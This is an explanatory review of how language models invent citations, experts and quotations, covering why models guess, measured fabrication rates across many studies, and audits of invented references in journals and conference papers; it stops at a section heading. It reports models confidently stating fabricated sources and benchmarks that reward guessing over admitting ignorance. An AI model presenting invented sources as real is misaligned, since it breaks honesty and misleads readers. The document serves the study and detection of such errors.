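# Detecting Fabricated Authorities and Sources in Language Model Outputs

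## What an invented source is and how a language model writes one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes cite books, papers, court cases, web pages and experts that do not exist. Researchers usually treat these inventions as a kind of hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Invented sources are particularly harmful because a citation gives readers a reason to trust a claim, by implying that somebody else has already done the work and that anyone can check it.

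Niimi (2026) gives a typical case in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model cited a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and attributed it to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. It placed the article in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, with a volume, an issue and page numbers.

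A reader can check four things about any source: existence (is it real?), identity (is it the work the reference describes, with the same authors, title and date?), support (does it say what the writer cites it for?) and standing (is it credible on this subject?). The marketing article doesn't exist, so the other three questions don't apply. A hurried reader could still accept it on all four, since the journal is real and the title sounds like something it would publish.

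### Kinds of failure

A *fabricated reference* points to a work, case, page or person that does not exist. The marketing article is also a *chimeric reference*, a fabricated reference assembled from plausible parts of real ones. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan did publish together in 2007, though the model gave them the initials P. and B. A real 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee has a title that begins "RFM and CLV". The form of a chimeric reference does not prove that a machine wrote it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in survey papers about AI, points out that an author working from memory, or a reference manager using data from a faulty source, could make some of the same errors.

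A *corrupted reference* points to a real work but has some details wrong, such as an author, the year or the identifier. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi the correct title of the "Switch Transformers" paper but credited it to Shazeer and four other people instead of Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found a correct immunotherapy title beside an identifier that led to an economics paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that a reviewer who clicks such a link sees a real paper and may check no further.

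Researchers draw the line between fabricated and corrupted references in different places. GPT-4.1 produced the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" with an author list that matches a famous 2020 article, "Generative adversarial networks". Niimi scored this as a real paper with mistakes. Topaz and colleagues required a title to be at least 90% similar to one in an index, so the same reference would count as fabricated under their rule. Two studies can therefore report different fabrication rates for the same text.

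Other failures involve no invented work. An article might cite a real trial of a blood-pressure drug as proof that the drug prevents dementia, when the trial measured only blood pressure. The source exists and the reference describes it correctly, but the source does not support the claim. Similarly, a chatbot might invent a quotation from a real person, writing that a central banker told a parliamentary committee that inflation targets were a fiction. The committee may well have met that day, so a reader can detect the invention only by checking the transcript. A source can also lack standing when everything else holds, as when a writer relies on a retracted paper or quotes a distinguished chemist on tax law.

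A *stale link* is a web address that once worked and no longer does, so looking it up fails even though nobody invented anything. On the screen, it looks the same as an address that never existed, which models also write. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the addresses models gave had never existed, even when the models had real search results.

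### Writing a reference from memory

*Citing from memory* means producing a reference from what the model learned in training, without looking anything up. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a vast body of text so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To write, the model runs the same predictor forward. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole reference is the product of these steps:

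P(reference) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Nobody recorded the probabilities behind the marketing article, but the parts that Niimi traced allow a plausible reconstruction. The requested format starts with an author, so surnames from the marketing literature become likely, and the model writes Chitturi. Raghunathan then becomes much likelier, because the two names appear together in a real reference. Two more surnames and a year complete the pattern. The topic makes "RFM and CLV" a likely opening for the title and a phrase about customer data a likely continuation. The title makes a marketing journal likely, and small round numbers are plausible enough for the volume and pages.

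A model generates identifiers the same way. A DOI, the code that publishers register for an article, begins with a prefix that belongs to the registrant. A model can easily get the prefix right because it recurs across many articles, but the rest of the code is close to arbitrary.

The model does not check a catalogue at any point in this process, though the same process can also produce true references. When Niimi tested GPT-4.1, it correctly listed all twelve authors, in order, for a well-known paper on image recognition, presumably because training had made each next name close to certain. The finished reference looks the same whether the model had one highly probable candidate at each step or a hundred improbable ones.

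When models invent a reference, they generally write a new one rather than repeat a fabrication already in circulation. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and had models supply the missing one. Fifty of the passages had carried a fabricated reference in print. The models' answers were not much like the printed fabrications, with a mean title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 and almost no identifiers in common.

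### Why obscure works fare worst

If a language model writes references only by predicting text, their accuracy should depend on how often the details are repeated in its training data. Thousands of bibliographies list the details of a famous paper in the same order, and each repetition makes the prediction more accurate. For a paper that few people mention, the model has to predict mostly from the general pattern of references in that field.

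Niimi tested this on GPT-4.1 without web search. Each prompt named one of twenty computer-science topics and requested five recent papers in a fixed template. Niimi checked the 100 records by hand against Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct, 68 described a real paper with mistakes, and 17 matched no paper. For 81 of the real papers, Niimi also scored how closely the model's record matched the true one and compared that score with the paper's citation count, a proxy for how often its details occur in training text. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75.

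Niimi derives two thresholds from the data. Recall begins to replace guesswork at about 90 citations, and from 1,248 citations upward the model reproduces records almost word for word. The upper threshold deserves little weight because it is the citation count of a single paper, the least cited in the cluster of near-perfect records. The study's list of errors also includes papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. Niimi attributes the error in the last, "Generative Adversarial Nets", to interference between famous papers with similar titles.

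Another of the study's comparisons is weaker than it looks. Niimi split the records at the median of 818 citations and found average scores, out of 2, of 1.245 in the upper half and 0.725 in the lower. The arithmetic works only if these averages include the 17 papers that do not exist, which have no citations. If all 17 are in the lower half, the real papers there average about 1.09, and most of the gap disappears. This problem does not affect the correlation of 0.75, which Niimi computed on real papers only.

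Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose, while co-authors and journal names stayed mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. Topaz and colleagues found the same difference between first authors and co-authors. Only 51.7% of references with a working identifier had a correct author list, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

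The two studies disagree on dates. Niimi found no relation between citations and a correct year, and concludes that models hardly learn years. Topaz and colleagues, however, found that the year was correct in 95.8% of the references they examined that had a working identifier. Niimi's prompt may explain the difference, because its template used 2023 as the sample year and all four of the faulty records that the study prints in detail are dated 2023.

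The study covers one model and one discipline, and the model chose which papers to name. Those papers had a median of 818 citations, which suggests that most were well known and that the data include few obscure works. *GhostCite* (2026), a large analysis of citation validity, found that the invented share of generated references rose from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. New papers have had little time to be mentioned in a model's training data, and those published after that data ends have no mentions in it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study of economics in which GPT-3.5 became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised.

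### Once-seen facts and the reward for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known theory of why models invent things. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. One of its examples is Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. When asked for the title, three chatbots each gave a different wrong answer, and two also named Harvard or MIT as the university instead of Carnegie Mellon.

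One half of their argument is about pretraining and concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from a pattern. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. A statistical estimator that goes back to Alan Turing then gives a chance of about 20% that the next birthday statement from the same source would concern someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. A model that imitates its source will state birthdays for these missing people as often as the source does, and with 365 dates to choose from, it will nearly always be wrong. So roughly 20% of the birthdays it states should be wrong.

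The theorem puts this as a floor:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. When N is one billion, the third term is about half a percentage point.

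The supplementary proof to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published in 2026, constructs a model that remembers every fact it has seen, even once, and still errs at about the singleton rate. Its errors fall on facts it never saw, and the number of once-seen facts only indicates how many of those there are. The singleton-rate result therefore does not mean that models get once-seen facts wrong, though people often retell it that way.

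The bound rests on strict assumptions and depends heavily on some of them. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, though real text does, and errors would tend to push the rate up. It also assumes that correct answers are random and independent of one another, that wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and that the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages and later training can undo. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier form of the bound and notes that it becomes uninformative for large collections of text unless one also assumes a certain regularity among the unseen facts.

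Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films. As they raised the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%, the rate of invention rose from about 0% to about 50%. Repeating a small part of the training examples, which deliberately spoils calibration, cut invention by up to 40%. The results support the direction the theory predicts, but the exact coefficients varied by type of model.

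The other half of the argument is that most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's chance of being right was above 75%.

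Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors this way, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the improvement. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but its effect on the models people use, and on their references in particular, is still an inference.

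The theory has a larger gap for invented references, which Kalai and Vempala (2023) acknowledge in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They observed that publications seldom appear only once, since authors, libraries and indexes all repeat them. They concluded that there is "no statistical reason" for pretraining to produce false references, and suggested limited model capacity as a possible cause. The *Nature* paper keeps this view, describing a neural network as a less reliable store of titles than a database. Niimi's results fit that explanation better than they fit the floor, because the model garbled papers with hundreds of citations, which have surely appeared more than once. Missing knowledge doesn't explain every hallucination either. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in 16–47% of the hallucinations it studied, the model gave a wrong answer despite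 having put substantial probability on the right concept.

The theory also does not make invention inevitable. The floor applies to calibrated models that have only been pretrained, and a model can escape it by declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, declined about half of the requests for a reference but still invented some of the references it supplied.

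### Which check answers which question

*Bibliographic audit* tests existence and identity by checking references against catalogues and databases of published works. *Attribution checking*, usually done by machine, tests support, which is whether a source backs the claim attached to it. Journalistic source-checking can address all four questions and examines standing most closely. *Retrieval grounding* happens before the model writes. It gives the model documents fetched for the question and has it answer and cite from them, which protects existence and identity but leaves support and standing open. Signals from the model itself, such as signs that it was guessing, bear mainly on existence. Any of these methods can raise a *false alarm* by flagging a real source as invented. How much a flag proves depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of references in the collection that are fabricated.

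## How often models invent references, books and experts when asked

In studies that made language models cite from memory, the share of invented references has ranged from 0% to 98%. An early study, by Walters and Wilder in 2023, found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Later studies cover many more models but don't agree on a figure. The rate varies with the model, subject and request, and researchers also count invented references in different ways.

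### The largest tests

*GhostCite* covers 13 models, each from a different company and released between December 2024 and September 2025. Each prompt named one of 40 fields of computer science and asked for 10, 20 or 30 references. The prompts asked for 375,440 references in total, but many answers were too badly formatted for the software to read, which left 331,809 to check. The software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the open web, and counted a reference as invented if it found no title more than 90% similar. By that rule, the models invented 50.3% of their references, ranging from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The researchers checked 400 of the flagged references by hand and found that only eight pointed to something real.

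The researchers switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning in half of the runs, which made no consistent difference. They reached the models through a third-party service, and they warn that its settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools. The rates are therefore probably close to those for models answering from memory.

Topaz and colleagues ran a biomedical test without web search and found a similar average but a wider range. Of the 24,518 responses from the 26 models they tested, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. The rate was 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Neither study's average means much by itself, because including a few more small models would have raised it.

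In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, tested ten small and mid-sized models in four academic fields. They produced 69,557 references, and the share that was invented ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those figures appear to include citations the models didn't have to recall from memory. In some prompts, Naser gave the models a list of real papers and told them to pick five, which is much easier than remembering papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose up to ten papers from 30, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was 0.36%.

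Mixing references picked from a list with references cited from memory affects GPT-5-mini's rate most. Naser collected 1,515 responses per model. Of these, 303 were controls, and 606 came from 101 topics with two wordings and three repetitions. In the remaining 600 or so, the model picked from a list, which produced some 3,000 references. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references in total, so perhaps 500 came from memory. Its low rate of invented references may mean mainly that it seldom cited from memory, not that it did so accurately.

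Naser also concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for them, because the 3,030 control responses contained none. But the control prompts told the models not to cite any papers, so the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

### One list, three rates

Suppose a student asks a model for ten references on coral bleaching. Five are correct in every detail. Two have the right title but the wrong co-authors, one describes a real paper under a garbled title, and two match nothing that anyone has published. The invented share depends on the rule:

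| References in the list | No such work exists | No closely matching title | Any detail is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 with wrong co-authors | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 with a garbled title | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 that match nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Rate** | **20%** | **30%** | **50%** |

Researchers have used all three rules. Niimi counted only records that matched no real work, which gave 17 in 100, whereas counting any mistake would have given 85. *GhostCite* compares only titles. Topaz and colleagues also compare titles to decide whether a reference is fabricated, but they separately report that every field was right in 14.9% of responses.

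The cut-off for a match can matter as much as the matching rule. Naser scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The title points depend on the proportion of distinct words the two titles share. Suppose a real paper has a six-word title and a six-word subtitle, and a model leaves off the subtitle but gets everything else right. The reference earns half of the title points and 70 overall. For the headline rates, Naser treats any reference scoring below 80 as invented, so this one would count as a hallucination.

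Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall fabrication rate in the same data from 41.7% to 17.4% and narrows the range across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. The lower cut-off probably gives a better estimate of how many references are invented, because a model with web search checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and classified 71 as real. Naser writes that the top three and bottom two models keep their places at the lower cut-off, but in the study's own table GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last.

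In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) left doubtful cases undecided. They put 144 questions to four models and checked 17,443 references against two databases. Under an ordinary prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references matched a real work, 15.7% matched nothing and 46.2% remained unresolved, so the invented share could be anything from about 16% to about 62%. The researchers then checked 35 unresolved references from across the study by hand. They judged 16 to be invented and four to be real, and could not settle the other 15.

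Fabrication rates also depend on which responses are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate in the biomedical test, 10.2%, because Topaz and colleagues divide by all responses and the model declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did supply a reference, it invented 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%, so its references were more reliable. Opus 4.8 is still the better choice for a user who would rather have no reference than a false one. *GhostCite* excludes unreadable answers from its rates, and these made up just over half of the answers from ByteDance's UI-TARS model.

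### Models, subjects and requests

Larger models generally invent less. Topaz and colleagues found that whenever a developer supplied several sizes, the smallest gave the fewest real papers with working identifiers. For Alibaba's Qwen3, the share rose from 0.9% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to 12.9% with 235 billion. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did better than the smaller Llama 4 Scout in both this test and Naser's. Whether a developer publishes a model's parameters matters much less. Naser found average rates of 41.3% for models with public parameters and 42.3% for the rest.

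A chatbot's brand name is a poor guide to how often it invents references. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval*, collected 400 references from the free versions of eight chatbots. Only 26.5% were entirely accurate, and nearly 40% were flawed or fabricated. Grok and DeepSeek invented none, but in *GhostCite*, Grok 4 Fast invented 80% of its references. The two studies probably tested different versions of Grok, and a chatbot on a public website may search the web before it answers.

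Rates also vary widely between subjects, though less than between models. In *GhostCite*, average rates ran from 28.80% in computation and language, the field that develops language models, to 80.19% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 21.84% of its references overall but 97.2% in digital libraries. Naser also found the lowest rate in language processing and AI, at 26.6%, and the highest in structural engineering, at 50.1%. AI researchers post most of their work openly online, while structural engineers publish largely in subscription journals, so models have probably seen AI references far more often.

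Some of the differences between fields come from the test itself. Grok 4 Fast scored 100% in artificial intelligence, and a manual check suggested that it had assembled its titles mostly from the example papers in the prompt.

Within a field, models also invent more references on obscure topics. Naser describes two studies that found this. In one, by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In the other, by Mugaanyi and colleagues, rates exceeded 80% when the prompt concerned lower-income countries.

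Models also tend to invent more references when asked for recent work. All ten models that Naser tested invented more when the prompt asked for recent advances than when it asked for the most influential papers. Zhao and colleagues required every reference to fall within a date range ending in 2025, typically five years long. With this requirement, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that matched a real work fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all the references had years inside the range, even when the researchers could not find the papers, so a user who checked only the dates would not have noticed the problem.

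Other changes in wording have mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey of related work with eight references instead of five, Claude Sonnet's share of real works rose to 47.5%, but the share for Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Models may respond to a survey request by naming the standard works in a field, which presumably helps only if they can recall enough of them.

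Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. The systems gave more invalid or inconsistent references when citation requirements were stricter, and made more unsupported claims about concepts when there were no such requirements. Thirty-six documents is a small sample for comparing four systems and several kinds of prompt, but the pattern makes sense. A model that has to cite a source for every statement will run out of sources it remembers, while a model without that requirement can leave the same doubtful statements uncited.

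Most of these tests apply that pressure by design. *GhostCite* requires a fixed number of references. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and then to list at least eight. A person who asks for "any papers you are sure of" and accepts two might see fewer invented references than the published rates suggest.

### Whether newer models do better

Naser's test includes two pairs of older and newer models from the same family, and they moved in opposite directions:

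| Model | Invented, cut-off at 80 | Invented, cut-off at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (older) | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini (newer) | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (older) | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (newer) | 56.8% | 22.8% |

With the stricter cut-off, OpenAI's rate fell by 33.9 percentage points and Anthropic's rose by 8.0. With the looser one, the changes shrank to 7.4 and 3.6 points. Another problem is that most of GPT-5-mini's references may have come from the lists. Naser suggests that Haiku 4.5 may have had narrower training data, that safety training may have had a side effect, or that Anthropic may not have tested for citation accuracy, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A newer model can evidently do worse than its predecessor, though two pairs of small models are weak evidence of a general trend.

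The biomedical test gives a better idea of the trend. Topaz and colleagues included five models released in 2026, which invented a reference in 35.3% of responses, compared with 55.4% for all the models tested. Their references were correct in every field 31.8% of the time, about twice the overall figure. Some of the gain comes from getting details right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses, but Sonnet got the authors right in 28.7% of those references and Opus in 78.7%. Opus is also the larger kind of model, so its later release may not explain the difference. The researchers point out that newer models may do better partly because their training data extends later.

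The models in that test were released by May 2026. Stronger ones have come out since, and the best evidence on them concerns law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from decided Thai court cases and checked every statute section they cited against the Thai statute book. Working from memory, the best models almost never invented a section. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Small models still did badly, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0%.

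A guessed citation is more likely to be real for a statute than for a paper. Statute sections are numbered in order, so if a model names a real, long code, a guessed section number will usually exist. The errors fit this explanation, since 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that does not exist, and only 3,606 gave a real law a section it does not have. The researchers also excluded citations they could not check against their collection, such as those to ministerial regulations it did not include.

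A model may cite a real section that is still the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the models' citations with those of the courts, using a score that reaches 1 when a model cites exactly the same sections. When citing from memory, 12 of the 13 commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60, and the other, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, scored 0.12.

There appears to be no published test of these late-2026 models citing scholarly papers from memory. The Thai results show that invention can almost disappear when a model has learned a body of text well, but not whether this holds for rarely cited papers, where a model has much less to learn from.

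### Experts, books and quotations

People also ask models to name experts, and several audits have checked whether those experts exist. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (2025) examined models' recommendations of physicists and found errors, including people who do not exist. Two later audits with the same title extend the method.

Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, sent 928,800 queries to 43 models. The prompts cast the model as a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a director looking for staff, in one of five countries, and asked for one, five or ten professors in a given field. The researchers searched for each name among 6.7 million scholars and, when they found it, checked the person's field, seniority and country. Lists were less factual when the prompt was set in South Africa and highly factual when it was set in Japan, though the lists for Japan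 leaned towards the same kind of very productive scholar. The content of the request, such as the field and the number of names, affected factual accuracy more than the choice of model did.

Narrower requests also reduced accuracy in physics. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) compared recommendations from 22 models with the publication records of the American Physical Society. When a prompt asked for 100 physicists, factual accuracy fell if it specified only women or equal numbers of women and men, but stayed high if it specified only men. Physics has had far fewer prominent women than men, so a model asked for 100 women has to draw on more names that rarely appear in its training text. The date limits probably made references less accurate in the same way. Giving Gemini models web search improved accuracy.

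These audits may undercount invented people, because a made-up name that is common will probably match a real scientist among the 6.7 million. They may also mistake a real physicist for an invented one if that physicist never published with the American Physical Society.

Models sometimes supply names even while saying that they can't. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list researchers' co-authors. One answer recommended checking Google Scholar and similar databases, then gave five full names as an example of what "a hypothetical search" might return. A program that extracted only the names would have lost those caveats.

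Models can also repeat invented people more often than invented papers. According to 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing*, researchers found that particular models reuse the same names so often that a name can be a clue to which model wrote a text. "Elena Vasquez", for example, was especially common in text from Claude Sonnet 4. Real people also have that name, so the name alone proves nothing about a particular author.

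Nobody seems to have run a comparable test for experts outside universities, such as the doctors, lawyers and consultants whom journalists quote. The rates for academics may not apply to these experts, because many of them lack the public list of publications that most academics have.

Books have been studied much less than papers, and there appears to be no large test that asks models for books alone. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista sorted their references by type and found that the worst chatbots failed particularly often on journal articles. That suggests chatbots do somewhat better on books, which would make sense because a book reference has no volume, issue or page range to get wrong, and a popular title appears in many places. But the study is too small to give a dependable rate for books, since its 400 references were spread over eight chatbots, five areas of knowledge and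 several types of document.

Librarians and archivists report that readers ask them for books, articles or files that a chatbot has made up. These reports are evidence that people act on invented references, but we can't use them to calculate how often models invent references. Staff don't see the references that readers found themselves or never looked for, and some of the failed requests come from ordinary copying mistakes.

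It also seems that no one has measured how often models invent quotations when they quote real people from memory. Such a test would be hard to build because researchers can check a title against an index of published works but have no comparable record of everything a person has said.

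## How many invented references reach journals, courts and official reports

Invented references are much rarer in print than in models' answers. Most references in a published paper don't come from a model, and authors, reviewers and editors remove some of those that do. In the large audits published so far, at most about 2% of references appear to be invented. But a paper usually has dozens of references, so even a small share of invented ones can affect many papers.

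### The two largest audits

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (This is not the same team as Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested models directly.) The papers came from four collections. Three are preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the team took a random 10% of its recent papers.

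The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and to correct titles that their software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

Some real works still had no match, as was true before ChatGPT, so the researchers don't label any single reference as invented. They treat the unmatched rate up to late 2022 as the ordinary level of error and count only the rise above it. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented.

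By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. The team estimates that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends held to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for 8,140 of the 12,738 in August, nearly two-thirds, and its figure appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample. The estimate for the year therefore depends heavily on the biomedical rate, which differs from the rate in the other large audit.

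Topaz and colleagues, who also ran the biomedical test of 26 models, published that audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they collected 125.6 million references from 2,471,758 PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article.

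CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. Software fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference. Where the two differed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the title, and as an error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

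The letter reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and by early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it had reached one in 277. The system's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the references are real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

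### Why the biomedical rates differ

The two teams examined the same archive and reached very different rates:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | All that looked academic | Only those with a PubMed identifier (77%) |
| Sign of invention | No index has the title | The identifier leads elsewhere and no index has the title |
| Allowance for error | Subtract the rate before 2023 | Filter out likely false alarms |
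| Invented references per 10,000 papers | About 1,400 (August 2025) | 51.3 (late 2025) |

The figure of 1,400 follows from the published data. The PubMed Central sample has about 51 references per paper, and 0.27% of 51 is 0.14 invented references per paper. That is about 27 times the rate Topaz and colleagues report.

Much of the gap probably comes from references without PubMed identifiers, which Topaz and colleagues left out. Authors seldom type these identifiers themselves. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested that publishers or PubMed Central usually add them later by matching each reference to a record. An invented paper has no record to match, so it should usually get no identifier and fall outside the audit. The audit would then mainly catch invented references for which a model supplied a false identifier or the matching software chose the wrong article.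 For both teams to be right, a little over 1% of the references without identifiers would have to be invented, which is plausible.

Zhao and colleagues may also have overcounted. Their method assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed constant after 2022, but a 2025 paper cites recent work that indexes may not have added yet, while the works cited in a 2021 paper have had years to appear. The Google Scholar search should catch many of the recent works, and they report that other versions of the analysis gave similar results.

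Their figures for whole papers are harder to reconcile with the 0.27%. The share of PubMed Central papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points. With 51 references each, those additional papers could have at most about five unmatched references apiece, or some 700 per 10,000 papers overall. The other half of the 1,400 would have to come from papers with a larger share of unmatched references, or from papers that already had one.

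A smaller check by *Nature*'s news team falls between the two audits. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes the team's work with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software. The company took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers put out in 2025 and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist.

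That is about 1.6% of the sample, and checking further down the list would probably have raised the figure. It is seven times the share that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025, though the comparison is loose because this sample covers all subjects. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate to more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million publications, which assumes that the five publishers are typical. The evidence suggests that the true biomedical rate is several times higher than the *Lancet* figures.

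### Computer-science conferences

Leading computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and several teams have audited conference papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. Their software searched for references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences and flagged 4,104 with no close match. They then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each.

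They found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, since the software ignored most references to work published elsewhere. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks for ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

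*GhostCite* examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking. Just over half were real academic works, and another 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid and appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. In 486 of those 604, the team could find no trace of at least one cited work.

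Estimates for a single conference can differ as much as those for biomedicine. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, put the share of papers with at least two likely hallucinated references at roughly 5%. Their total includes some corrupted references, because they also count those with substantially wrong author lists. Errors by the checking software can distort a rate even more. The re-audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* cut an earlier figure for AI survey papers from 17% to 0.14%.

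### A few in many papers

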